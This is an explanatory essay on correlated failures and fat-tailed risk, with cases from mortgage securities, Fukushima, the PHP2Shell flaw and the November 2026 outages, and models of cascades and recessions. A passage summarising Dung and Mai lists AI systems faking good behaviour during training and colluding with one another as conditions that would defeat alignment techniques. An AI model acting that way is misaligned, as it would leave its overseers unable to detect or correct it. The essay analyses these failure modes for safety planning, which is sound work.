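The link between two quantities can be stronger at extreme values than at ordinary ones. Two share prices, for example, may move together only loosely in most weeks and still crash on the same day. To measure this tail dependence, statisticians take the cases in which one quantity is in its worst 1 per cent and find the proportion in which the other is too. They then repeat this for the worst 0.1 per cent and for still smaller fractions. If the proportion levels off above zero, the quantities are tail-dependent.

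A correlation coefficient cannot show how strongly two quantities are linked at their extremes, because it describes the whole range with one number. Analysts have often filled the gap with a Gaussian model, which links the quantities as a bell curve in several dimensions would. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 and one quantity is 3 standard deviations above its average. The model then predicts about 1.5 for the other, with a typical error of 0.87, so the second must exceed its prediction by 1.7 typical errors to reach 3. If the first is at 5, the second must exceed its prediction by 2.9 typical errors to reach 5. This distance keeps growing at higher thresholds, so the chance that the second quantity is extreme when the first is falls toward zero, which means the Gaussian model has no tail dependence.

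A different model keeps the correlation at 0.5 but multiplies both quantities by the same random factor, as if some periods were turbulent for everything at once. This factor is a hidden condition that varies by degree. Statisticians call the resulting link a t copula, here with four degrees of freedom.

| If one quantity is in its worst … | Chance the other is too, if independent | Gaussian model | Shared-factor model |
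|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 24% | 34% |
| 1% | 1% | 13% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 26% |

The gap between the two models widens with more quantities. If five share prices are each correlated with one another at 0.5, all five have one of their worst 1 per cent of days on the same day about once in 51 years under the Gaussian model, and about once in seven years under the shared-factor model. A few years of ordinary data would not easily distinguish the models, because they differ most on extreme days, which have the fewest observations.

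### Mortgage securities in 2008

Securities built from American mortgages depended on this kind of calculation. Suppose a bank pools 100 equal mortgages, each with a 5 per cent chance of default, and sells a "senior" share of the pool that loses money only if more than 20 borrowers default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is about one in 50 million. Now suppose house prices slump one time in twenty, and 43 per cent of borrowers default in a slump and 3 per cent otherwise. Each mortgage still has a 5 per cent chance of default, but the senior share now loses money one time in twenty.

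Banks and rating agencies did allow for some correlation, often with a Gaussian model that the statistician David X. Li had published in 2000. But their data came from a period when house prices had not fallen nationwide. According to Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Standard & Poor's had estimated a 0.12 per cent chance that its top-rated collateralised debt obligations, which bundled slices of many loan pools, would default within five years. About 28 per cent of them defaulted, more than 200 times the predicted rate.

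Dependence accounts for only part of that gap. Lending standards had fallen, so the agencies also underestimated how many individual borrowers would default. And a Gaussian model with a much higher correlation would have given some warning, so the choice of model was one mistake among several.

### Backups that fail together

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant had 13 emergency diesel generators, and the tsunami of March 2011 disabled 12 of them by flooding the generators or equipment they depended on. Many of the generators stood in basements near the sea, where one wave could reach them all. If each had failed independently one time in a hundred, a given 12 would have failed together once in 10²⁴ attempts.

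The two earlier tsunamis in the historical record, in 869 and 1611, suggest a rate of about one every 570 years, or a 7 per cent chance over the plant's 40 years of operation. This estimate is crude because a large tsunami on that coast might not be high at the plant, but adding more generators to the same basements would not have lowered the chance. The generator that kept running was cooled by air instead of seawater and stood in a separate building on higher ground.

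Reliability engineers allow for this with a "beta factor", the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause common to all the backups. Suppose that each generator fails one time in a hundred, and that 5 per cent of those failures hit every generator at once. A second generator cuts the chance of losing all power from 1 per cent to 0.06 per cent. A third cuts it to 0.05 per cent, which is the chance of a shared failure, so ten more would barely reduce it.

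AI developers rely on layers of protection too. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines how far these layers would fail together. If ten safety techniques each fail 10 per cent of the time and are independent, all ten fail once in ten billion cases. If their failures are perfectly correlated, the chance that all ten fail is 10 per cent, which is higher than for a single technique that fails 1 per cent of the time.

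They compare seven techniques for alignment, meaning methods of giving AI systems safe goals and behaviour. Three are cheap to add to current training:

- Human feedback: training rewards the answers that human raters prefer.
- AI feedback: another AI system does the rating, following written principles.
- Weak-to-strong training: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model.

The other four are further from ordinary practice or work differently:

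- Debate: two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.
- Representation engineering: researchers find and alter the internal patterns linked to traits such as dishonesty.
- Iterated amplification: people split hard tasks into parts for weaker systems, then train a stronger system on the combined work.
- Scientist AI: a proposed design that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.

Dung and Mai then go through seven conditions under which a technique might fail.

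| Condition | Techniques it might defeat |
|---|---|
| Developers will not pay the cost of safety | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Systems learn early in training to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
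| Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, causes wider misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Systems carry the wrong lessons from training into new situations | All except Scientist AI |

They mark debate as unclear on cost, and Scientist AI as unclear on capabilities and on collusion. Their discussion is less favourable than their table in two places. They argue that very high capabilities could defeat Scientist AI, and that deception and collusion might affect iterated amplification.

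The three techniques that demand little of developers share five of the seven conditions, so using all three adds little protection against, for example, a system that fakes good behaviour. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of those conditions, but they would require developers to sacrifice a lot of performance or do a lot more work. The most promising pair in the table is debate and representation engineering, which share only the last condition. Nobody has yet shown that debate works in practice with the most capable systems, or that the two can be combined.

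Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often choose a technique whose weaknesses differ from those of existing techniques over a more reliable one that shares them. Suppose an existing safeguard fails 10 per cent of the time. Adding a second that fails 5 per cent of the time, but only when the first does, leaves a 5 per cent chance that both fail. Adding one that fails 30 per cent of the time, independently of the first, leaves a 3 per cent chance.

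The comparison gives no probabilities, so it cannot show how strongly the failures are correlated. Two techniques may both be vulnerable to deception without failing against the same deceptive system. The comparison also leaves out safety evaluations and the monitoring of systems in use, which could catch some of what all seven techniques miss. Still, the table establishes that nobody should multiply the failure rates of human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training as though they were independent.

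### A flaw in the software behind most websites

The programming language PHP runs some 70 per cent of websites, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026). In 2024, researchers found several bugs in it that looked worrying but that they could not exploit, and the bugs stayed unfixed. In 2026, a team at the security firm Calif developed working attacks with help from AI. The attacks used two flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell. When the flaws became public in October, many security specialists expected mass break-ins to websites.

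Shared software, like the housing slump, makes failures more likely to happen together. If every site ran its own code, attackers would probably find a way into one site or another more often, but no single discovery would threaten most of the web in the same week.

By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). Four days later, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that there was still no known widespread exploitation. One researcher had recorded 35 successful break-ins, all on decoy servers deliberately set up to favour the attacker.

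The decoys help explain why a flaw common to many websites had not caused a disaster across them. The websites used the same language with different settings, and an attack that works on one configuration may fail on another. That protection was limited, however. SC Media UK also reported that the security firm Trail of Bits had an unreleased attack, which its chief executive said worked against several standard configurations. Many sites may have been spared because the people with the best attack did not use it and because others installed the fixes in time.

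Later accounts differ on how serious the episode was. Whittaker wrote on 30 October that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. On 4 November, the headline of Ferreira's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) referred to a new chained attack that "ravages servers". A month later, Irei asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether it had been a real emergency or "mass hysteria".

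### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026, people saw a series of failures and looked for a shared cause, whereas in the PHP case they knew of a shared cause and waited to see whether failures would follow. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists nine incidents between 12 and 17 November, affecting Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Workday, Anthropic, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency, Apple and Marriott. The FAA grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours. According to Newsday's *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (2026), Homeland Security secretary Markwayne Mullin said on television that officials had told him the events were unrelated, then passed on an unnamed adviser's belief that AI was behind them.

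A cluster of failures is evidence of a common cause only if separate failures would rarely produce one. Testing that requires a counting rule set before the cluster was noticed. Downdetector, a site that collects users' complaints, defines a large outage as more than 50,000 US reports about one company in a day. *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the site records slightly more than one large outage a week on average and recorded four that week.

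If large outages are independent and average 1.1 a week, any given week has about a 2.6 per cent chance of four or more. Because a year has 52 weeks, about three years in four would still contain at least one such week. In the previous year, Christmas week and a week in June had both been worse.

If large outages were independent, a week with five or more should come about once in three and a half years at that rate, so those two weeks are more than expected. Large outages therefore seem to bunch somewhat, perhaps because companies share suppliers and busy seasons. Mark Giles, research director at Downdetector's parent company, compared the week to waiting for a bus and then seeing several come at once. That is an awkward comparison for a coincidence, since buses bunch because a late bus has more passengers to pick up and falls further behind.

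A count made after the fact gives a very different answer. Sellers (2026), in *FAA, NSA, Banks, Apple Pay, Outages*, searched for significant failures at nationally important institutions. The search found seven in the 87 days before the cluster, with never more than two in six days, and then nine in six days. If failures were independent and occurred at the earlier rate, the chance of nine in six days would be roughly one in 400 million.

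The problem is how the outages were counted. Downdetector's average implies about 13 large outages over those 87 days, and although the definitions differ, a search through old news probably misses failures that nobody was compiling at the time. In November reporters were compiling them, and Hotel Dive covered Marriott's sign-in problems as part of a "flurry" of outages. "Nationally important" is also open to interpretation. Hochstein and Sellers each list nine incidents, but only Hochstein includes Anthropic and only Sellers includes Amazon Web Services.

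A weaker kind of common cause is harder to rule out. Senator Mark Warner argued that AI tools were finding software flaws so fast that organisations were straining their systems by rushing to fix the flaws. Such a rush could make every outage more likely without directly linking any two. If the rush had doubled the outage rate to 2.2 a week, the chance of four or more in a week would be 18 per cent instead of 2.6 per cent. The cluster is therefore seven times as likely under a doubled rate, which is evidence for a doubling but doesn't establish one by itself.

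The evidence from a longer period, however, counts against a doubled rate. Gioino reported that the number of outages in the past 30 days was typical because October had been quiet, and *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) gives the typical number as five. Five outages in 30 days are nearly five times as likely at the normal rate as at double that rate. A smaller increase, or one that began only in November, would be consistent with both figures.

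Timing reveals little about whether the incidents were connected, so their causes matter more. Microsoft blamed a months-old bug combined with heavier traffic and reduced server capacity. The FAA's investigation pointed to work on its network in Arkansas, where a contractor had been installing a new router. Workday's backup site wrote to its live databases by mistake, Chase had a software bug, and Apple cited an internal update. Walker wrote that organisations had attributed most of the outages to software patching, but Hochstein found only one case, the NSA's, in which reports explicitly mentioned work on security flaws.

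*NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports that fixes for PHP caused about three days of disruption on the NSA's classified internal network. Shared software can therefore cause failures even without an attacker, if everyone who uses it has to change it in a hurry.

When officials called the outages unrelated, they were mainly denying that a common attacker had caused them or that one had set off another. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that they were separate but "associated with maintenance and technical changes" (ABC News, *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*, 2026). That does not rule out Warner's explanation. The evidence about causes comes largely from the organisations that failed. Hanson (2026) points out in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board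 Sits Vacant* that the federal board that reviewed major cyber incidents has had no members since January 2025, so no independent body has compared the cases.

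## When harms add up and when they multiply

A count of failures, like the tally of outages in November 2026, gives every failure equal weight. When harms differ in size, an extreme total can come from several moderate harms or one enormous one. Which is more likely depends on how fat the tails of the distribution of harms are and whether the harms add up or multiply.

### Catastrophes and conspiracies

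Mathematicians have an exact version of the idea that one extreme value can dominate a fat-tailed total. Take two or more independent harms, X₁ to Xₙ, that are never negative and all have the same probabilities of reaching each size. Their distribution is subexponential if, as the level t rises,

P(X₁ + … + Xₙ > t) ÷ P(largest of them > t) → 1

If the largest harm exceeds a level t, so does the total. Under a subexponential distribution, when the total exceeds a high t, one harm has almost always exceeded it alone. Equivalently, as t rises, the chance that the total of n harms exceeds t approaches n times the chance that any given harm does.

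Nair, Wierman and Zwart (2022), in *Catastrophes, Conspiracies, and Subexponential Distributions*, call this the catastrophe principle. Under the opposite, the conspiracy principle, the chance that the largest harm passes t becomes negligible compared with the chance that the total does. An extreme total then almost always consists of several harms that are each below t. ("Conspiracy" does not imply that anyone planned it.)

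*The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails* criticizes the way different fields use "fat-tailed", "heavy-tailed" and "long-tailed" to mean different things. It calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of passing a level eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, which falls by the same proportion with each equal step upwards. Here, "fat-tailed" means subexponential, which is true of nearly all the heavy-tailed distributions in common use.

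### Adding two harms

Suppose two independent harms each follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Negative values represent better-than-average years. The chance that the sum exceeds 6 is about 1 in 90,000. The chance that either harm exceeds 6 on its own is about 1 in 500 million, which makes the sum about 5,600 times as likely to exceed 6. When the sum does exceed 6, the most likely combination is about 3 and 3.

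Now suppose that each harm follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and an exponent of 1.5. The chance that a harm exceeds x is then x to the power of −1.5, and the average harm is 3. (With an exponent of 1 or less, even the average would be infinite.) The chance that the two harms sum to more than 100 is 0.21 per cent, and the chance that at least one of them exceeds 100 by itself is 0.20 per cent. The chance that both exceed 50 is only 0.0008 per cent.

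The reason is that an extreme total is far easier to reach with two harms of half the size than with one large harm when harms are normal, but far harder when they are Pareto. A normal harm passes 3 about once in 740 times, so two both do so about once in 550,000, while a single harm passes 6 about once in a billion. A Pareto harm passes 50 once in 354 times, so two both do so once in 125,000, while a single harm passes 100 once in 1,000.

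The table gives the chance that the larger harm passes a level alone, as a percentage of the chance that the total passes it.

| Level for normal harms | Larger harm alone | Level for Pareto harms | Larger harm alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57% | 10 | 71% |
| 4 | 2.7% | 100 | 96% |
| 6 | 0.02% | 1,000 | 99.6% |

Both principles describe what happens as the level rises, and the contrast between them is weak at modest levels. When two Pareto harms total more than 10, both are below 10 in nearly three cases out of ten. When there are many harms, the catastrophe principle applies to the excess over the expected total. A thousand such harms have an expected total of 3,000, so a total above 100 is not unusual.

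These results weaken the common argument that several moderate, independent harms will add up to a catastrophe. If harms are thin-tailed and add up, an extreme total does come from several moderate shocks, but such totals are very rare. If harms are fat-tailed, an extreme total usually comes from one large shock, as Taleb argued about ruin. In 2010, for example, a single earthquake in Haiti caused an estimated 316,000 of the world's roughly 320,000 earthquake deaths.

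### Multiplying ordinary factors

Harms can also multiply, as the length of a power cut and the number of ventilator patients did in the earlier example. With many factors, the product can become extreme even though each factor is ordinary.

Suppose a harm starts at 1 and ten independent factors each double or halve it with equal probability. There are 1,024 equally likely combinations. The most common result, in 252 of them, is five doublings and five halvings, which leave the harm at 1. Ten combinations have nine doublings and raise the harm to 256, and one has ten doublings and raises it to 1,024. These 11 combinations are about 1 per cent of the total but account for 38 per cent of the expected harm. If the harm were instead the sum of the ten factors, each equal to 2 or one half, it would average 12.5 and could not exceed 20.

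The logarithm turns the product back into a sum:

log(Y₁ × … × Yₙ) = log Y₁ + … + log Yₙ

By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent quantities of similar, limited spread is approximately normal. The logarithm of a product of many such factors is the sum of their logarithms, so it is also approximately normal, which makes the product approximately lognormal. The lognormal distribution is fat-tailed, so many individually unremarkable factors can produce a fat-tailed harm.

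The product of just two thin-tailed factors can be heavy-tailed. In *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, Wierman multiplies two independent exponential quantities, which are thin-tailed. The product passes 100 whenever both factors pass 10. If each factor averages 1, the chance that both pass 10 is about 1 in 485 million, whereas the chance that a single factor passes 100 is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. The same argument works at every threshold, so the product's tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve.

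The idea of convergence applies most strongly when harms multiply. For the product to exceed 250, at least nine of the ten factors have to go the wrong way together, so the conspiracy principle applies to the factors. But across many such episodes, the final harm from one would be much larger than the others, as the catastrophe principle predicts. A single enormous loss can therefore result from a convergence, as the Iberian blackout did.

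Prevention also works differently in the two cases. If fat-tailed harms add up, removing one moderate harm barely changes the chance of an extreme total. When the ten factors are multiplied, holding one of them at 1 cuts the chance of the product passing 250 from 1.1 to 0.2 per cent, because all nine others would then have to double.

The fat tail depends on how widely the factors vary. If each of the ten multiplied or divided the harm by 1.1 instead of 2, the worst possible product would be 2.6. The lognormal is an approximation that is most reliable for ordinary outcomes. It has no upper limit, whereas ten doublings can multiply the harm by at most 1,024. If one factor is Pareto and the others are thin-tailed, an extreme product is usually due mostly to the Pareto factor.

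### When the harms share a cause

These calculations all assume that the harms or factors are independent. If they were fully dependent, so that they always took the same value, the three examples would change by very different amounts.

| | Independent | Fully dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Two normal harms add up to more than 6 | 0.0011% | 0.13% |
| Two Pareto harms add up to more than 100 | 0.21% | 0.28% |
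| Ten factors multiply to more than 250 | 1.1% | 50% |

A shared cause makes the extreme normal total about 120 times as likely, because the two harms no longer have to be large independently. It raises the chance of the extreme Pareto total by only a third, because one large harm was usually enough to produce it. With ten Pareto harms instead of two, full dependence would make very high totals about three times as likely. In the product, a cause that pushes every factor in the same direction gives an otherwise rare outcome about a 50% chance. Estimating a worst case by multiplying factors therefore requires knowing how they are linked, which matters less when adding fat-tailed harms.

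The catastrophe principle can still hold when harms are partly dependent. Foss and Richards (2010), in *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables*, study harms that are independent except for a hidden condition they share. In one example, the condition is a number, γ, and a harm exceeds the level x with probability e^(−x^γ), so a lower γ means a fatter tail.

If γ can lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1, an extreme total still comes almost entirely from one harm. Even in the worst case, γ = 0.5, the chance that a harm exceeds 10,000 is only e⁻¹⁰⁰, so a second extreme harm remains very unlikely after the first.

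The principle fails if γ can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. When γ is close enough to zero, a harm has about a 37 per cent chance of exceeding even a very high level, so one extreme harm is strong evidence that γ is close to zero. The chance that a second harm is also extreme then levels off at about 22 per cent, which is a case of tail dependence. About one in eight extreme totals contains two harms that would each have made the total extreme on its own. How often extremes occur together therefore depends on whether values of γ near zero can be ruled out.

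Foss and Richards also prove that dependence between the harms hardly matters when one has a much fatter tail than the rest. If a Pareto-distributed harm is added to several normally distributed ones, the chance of a very high total is about the same as the chance that the Pareto harm alone reaches that total, however closely the harms are linked.

### Disasters that need several large shocks

The catastrophe principle assumes that one harm can be large enough to cause the disaster, but limits on individual harms can prevent that. If each of the two Pareto harms is capped at 60, their total can still pass 100, but only when two large harms converge, each exceeding 40. The chance of disaster then falls from about 1 in 480 to about 1 in 74,000.

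Rhee, Blanchet and Zwart (2017) work out the general case in *Sample Path Large Deviations for Heavy-Tailed Lévy Processes and Random Walks*. One of their examples is an insurer that passes its largest claims on to other insurers, so that no claim costs it more than b. If ruin requires losses of a, it takes at least a/b large claims, rounded up, so an insurer with reserves of 2.5 and a cap of 1 is ruined only if it faces at least three.

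The number of claims needed to cause ruin determines how fast the risk falls as the insurer grows. Suppose the insurer takes on 100 times as many claims and raises its reserves and the cap by the same factor. With a Pareto exponent of 1.5, the chance of ruin would fall about tenfold if one claim could cause it, and about a thousandfold if it took three. Each additional claim needed multiplies the chance of ruin by another small probability, much as an additional required step does in a chain.

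Rhee and colleagues find that, when ruin happens, it most likely comes from the smallest number of large claims that can cause it, scattered across the period rather than arriving together. These claims ruin the insurer only if losses accumulate faster than it can rebuild its reserves. By the same logic, a society that can absorb any single shock may still be vulnerable to a second that arrives before it has recovered from the first.

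The claims in this model are independent. A common cause could produce all three together, and in that case the thousandfold reduction would no longer hold. The cap also has to hold in the worst cases, and an insurer's cap fails if the companies that took on the excess can't pay.

### From small sector shocks to deep recessions

Economists have tried to explain deep recessions by how separate shocks combine. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Microeconomic Origins of Macroeconomic Tail Risks*, examined US economic growth from 1947 to 2015. Growth fits a normal distribution well if the best and worst 5 per cent of quarters are excluded, but in the full data very good and very bad quarters are more common than they would be under a normal distribution.

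In their model, every sector receives an independent shock to its productivity. Total output (GDP) depends on the shocks, ε₁ to εₙ, through a weighted sum:

log GDP = v₁ε₁ + … + vₙεₙ

Each weight, v, is the sector's sales divided by GDP. A sector can have a large weight because consumers buy a lot from it or because many other sectors use what it makes. The result depends on the tails of the shocks:

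- Normal shocks never produce more deep recessions than a normal distribution predicts, however unequal the sectors are.
- Pareto shocks always do, even if all sectors are the same size, because some sector is likely to have a very large shock.
- Exponential shocks, which have somewhat fatter tails than normal ones but still count as thin-tailed here, do so only if some sectors are dominant.

Acemoglu and colleagues measure dominance by dividing the largest weight by the typical weight (the root mean square). When all sectors have equal weight, the measure is 1 and the shocks largely cancel out. The third result holds when dominance keeps growing as economists divide the economy into finer sectors.

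Suppose that one sector accounts for half the variance of GDP and many tiny sectors account for the rest. With exponential shocks, a fall of five standard deviations has a chance of about 1 in 16,000, compared with 1 in 3.5 million under a normal distribution. Most of that fall comes from the dominant sector, so even thin-tailed shocks can produce a disaster that comes mainly from one sector if the weights are unequal enough.

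In the model, an economy can also become calmer and more dangerous at once. Its ordinary ups and downs depend on the sum of the squared weights of all sectors, while extreme falls depend heavily on the largest weight. If most sectors shrink in importance but the largest does not, normal years become steadier and the risk of extreme falls grows relative to ordinary volatility. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest this may describe the decades of low volatility in the United States that ended in 2007.

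A simulation of US GDP with the actual sector weights from 2007 and exponentially distributed shocks produced more extreme changes than a normal distribution would, starting at about two standard deviations. The excess disappeared when all sectors had equal weights. Data on 459 manufacturing industries suggest that real shocks have tails between those of the normal and exponential distributions, somewhat closer to the exponential.

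The model does less well at explaining why so many industries decline together. In 1973 and 2008, GDP fell by two standard deviations. Output also fell by two standard deviations in about 11 per cent of manufacturing industries in 1973 and 14 per cent in 2008, compared with 3 per cent in other years. When GDP fell that far in the simulation, at least 10 per cent of sectors fell with it only 0.17 per cent of the time. Without supply links the figure was practically zero, so the links help, but even with them, independent shocks almost never produce declines as widespread as those in the two recessions. A common cause, or a financial crisis that spread from one industry to the next, would explain them more easily.

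A sector's size in ordinary times can also be a poor guide to the damage its loss could do. In *Tail Risk in Production Networks*, Dew-Becker (2023) compares electricity with restaurants, which are of similar size in the US economy. Spending on restaurants and accommodation fell by 40 per cent in early 2020 without a catastrophic effect on GDP, but a large loss of electricity would stop production almost everywhere. In the model, large shocks pass through sectors where businesses cannot easily replace a missing input and stop at sectors where they can. A new input that nothing else can replace may therefore make an economy less sensitive to small shocks and more sensitive to large ones. Dew-Becker gives semiconductors as an example.

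When inputs are hard to replace, neither the weighted sum nor the reassuring result about normal shocks holds. *Computing Endogenous Transformations in Processing Networks* (2026) applies normal shocks to a production network fitted to data and gets a lopsided distribution with a heavy tail on the loss side.

A more basic objection is that these models let the economy adjust fully to one set of shocks before the next arrives. In *Shock Propagation and Macroeconomic Fluctuations*, Mandel and Veetil (2026) let new shocks arrive while the effects of old ones are still spreading from firm to firm, so good and bad effects from different dates partly cancel. In a reconstruction of the US network of buyers and sellers, this made swings in output about ten times smaller. Extreme falls shrink even more than ordinary swings because they require what they call "an unusually sustained alignment of waves".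 But their model leaves out inventories, and in earlier models that included them, slow adjustment amplified shocks. Part of that disagreement is about measurement, since slow adjustment can make growth steadier from one period to the next while letting the level of output drift further from normal.

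## When one crisis sets off another

How bad a cascade gets, whether in an economy or a power grid, depends on what starts it and how many more failures each failure causes.

### The branching model

A branching model divides a cascade into generations. The first failure directly causes some number of others, each of those may cause more, and the cascade ends when a generation causes none. Let R be the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. One initial failure then leads to an average of R failures in the next generation, R² in the one after that, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is:

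1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R)

Epidemiologists use the same formula for infections that spread too weakly between people to sustain an epidemic. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* compares two such pathogens, whose outbreaks always die out. One has an R of 0.1 and causes an average of 1.1 cases per outbreak, while the other has an R of 0.9 and causes an average of 10.

Individual cascades vary widely around the average. The table assumes that the number of failures each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution, which is reasonable when many further failures are possible and each is unlikely.

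| R | Expected total | Chance of at least 100 failures | Chance of at least 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 in 60 billion | practically zero |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.7% | practically zero |
| 0.99 | 100 | 7% | 0.17% |
| 1 | infinite | 8% | 0.8% |

At R = 1, cascade sizes are fat-tailed, since a cascade a hundred times as large is only a tenth as likely. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) describes how, when R is just below 1, sizes follow the same pattern up to a certain point, after which larger cascades become rare much faster. The faster decline begins at around 200 failures when R is 0.9 and around 20,000 when it is 0.99. The tail is technically thin for any R below 1, but if R is 0.99 in a system with only a few thousand parts, the faster decline would begin only beyond the size of the whole system.

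If R is above 1, some cascades never die out by themselves. When R is 1.1, about 82 per cent still stop early, and the other 18 per cent grow until nothing is left to disrupt or someone stops them.

### Connectedness and the first shock

The expected total is the number of initial failures divided by 1 − R, so doubling the first shock doubles the total. Raising R from 0.9 to 0.95 also doubles it, and raising R from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by ten. When failures rarely spread, the same proportional increase has little effect, and going from 0.1 to 0.11 adds only about 1 per cent. If R is above 0.5, a small percentage increase in R raises the total more than the same percentage increase in the first shock.

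Analysts who study each system alone can miss how close R is to 1. Suppose each failure in a power or telephone network causes, on average, 0.6 more failures in the same network and 0.3 in the other. A power engineer who considers only how power failures cause other power failures would expect one failure to lead to a total of 2.5, including the first. But each failure causes 0.9 others across the two networks, so the expected total is 10.

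Qi, Ju and Sun (2014), in *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes*, developed this kind of model for blackouts. They used a matrix showing how many failures of one type a failure of another type causes on average. The matrix's largest eigenvalue plays the role of R. In simulated blackouts on a standard test network, they counted failed lines, cuts to customers' supply and disconnected parts of the grid. The system was closer to the critical value of 1 when they allowed for the different types setting one another off.

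AI could strengthen such links. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, describes AI systems as "hyper-connectors" that join formerly separate domains. For example, one model's biased output can become another's input and pass on the error.

Connections also absorb small shocks, because a region with a surplus can help one with a shortage. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, illustrate the trade-off with 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Tying them together makes each one less likely to fall, but if they fall, they all fall at once. In the branching model, new links might cut the number of initial failures from ten a year to two while raising R from 0.5 to 0.95. The expected total would then double from 20 failures a year to 40.

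Real blackouts have the fat tail that the model produces near R = 1. *Robustness of Power-law Behavior in Cascading Failure Models* (2016) cites evidence of it in the sizes of large North American blackouts. But a fat tail can also arise without long cascades. In the simulations in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020), nearly 98 per cent of blackouts under moderate load involved a single disconnection, and even under high load 90 per cent did. A single disconnection can leave millions of people without power if it cuts off a large city. A fat-tailed record of disasters is therefore weak evidence that one failure usually triggers many others.

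### Slow trends and ordinary triggers

The branching model counts failures, but a crisis can also be a lasting change in how a whole system behaves. Arnscheidt and colleagues compare the system to a ball in a valley. Stabilising feedbacks bring the ball back after a small push, but a large enough push sends it over the ridge and down the other side, where other feedbacks carry it further away.

A slow trend can make a system easier to tip into crisis without changing its current state. Suppose a system receives one random disturbance a week, drawn from a normal distribution, and only a disturbance of more than four standard deviations can tip it. That happens about once in 600 years. If the trend continues until two standard deviations are enough, it happens about once in ten months, even though the disturbances are no larger than before. Preventing the first such disturbance would then delay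 the crisis by less than a year on average, until the next one arrived.

The slow trend can be a rise in R, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. Each new link looks minor as R rises from 0.95 to 1.05, but once R passes 1, an ordinary failure has some chance of spreading through the entire system.

Whether thresholds also make the damage fat-tailed depends on further assumptions. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models an AI system whose condition is a single number, such as how far its behaviour departs from what people intended. A second quantity, the control parameter, varies at random and might stand for the computing power used in training or the intensity of attacks on the system. The system stays near a safe condition, with zero loss, unless this parameter exceeds a threshold, in which case the system moves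 to a different condition and the loss can be arbitrarily large. Perrier argues that the chance of an extreme loss then closely follows the chance that the parameter crosses the threshold.

In Perrier's main example, the system's condition grows with the square root of how far the parameter is past the threshold. If the loss is the square of the condition, it is proportional to that distance, so its tail is as fat as the parameter's. A normally distributed parameter then gives a thin-tailed loss. If the parameter has a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.5, the loss has the same tail exponent. But if the loss grows with the fourth power of the condition, that exponent falls to 0.75 and the expected loss becomes infinite.

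The fat tail in this example therefore comes from the parameter and from how steeply losses rise, not from the threshold alone. Perrier does say that the result needs a parameter with a suitable tail. Another problem with the proof is that the theorem assumes the parameter can be closer to the threshold when the loss is larger, whereas in the example larger losses require the parameter to go further past the threshold. Perrier uses no data and doesn't specify what the parameter would be in a real AI system. If researchers could identify such a parameter, keeping it well below the threshold would limit the chance of an extreme loss.

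### Bales's polycrisis model

The most explicit argument that AI harms could trigger and worsen one another comes from a philosopher at Oxford, Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*. A polycrisis is a set of crises whose interactions make the whole worse than the sum of its parts. Bales starts from three assumptions about the coming decades:

- Many people, governments and companies hold power, and no single one dominates the world.
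- AI speeds up social and technological change, but people can still keep up with it, at least with the help of AI tools.
- AI agents become common, but none pursues a goal without limit, as in the thought experiment about a system that conquers the world to make paperclips.

Bales also assumes that AI becomes much more capable and central to the economy, the military and research. He makes these assumptions, without arguing for them, to set aside the sudden takeovers that dominate the literature and ask whether AI could still cause an existential catastrophe.

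His first claim is that AI will cause several distinct harms: cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, the spread of biological and other weapons, accidents, lower wages or unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. Not all of them have to happen, as long as enough do. Since anyone could lengthen the list by dividing harms more finely, he counts them separately only where that is natural and useful.

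The second claim is that the harms interact, so together they do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. Bales mainly argues that some harms weaken society's ability to deal with others, in four ways. Unemployment and inequality can lead to unrest that weakens the state. Repeated emergencies can use up money, staff and attention, as Covid-19 did in British hospitals. Wealthy people who can protect themselves may have less reason to act. And disinformation can keep people from agreeing on what the problems are.

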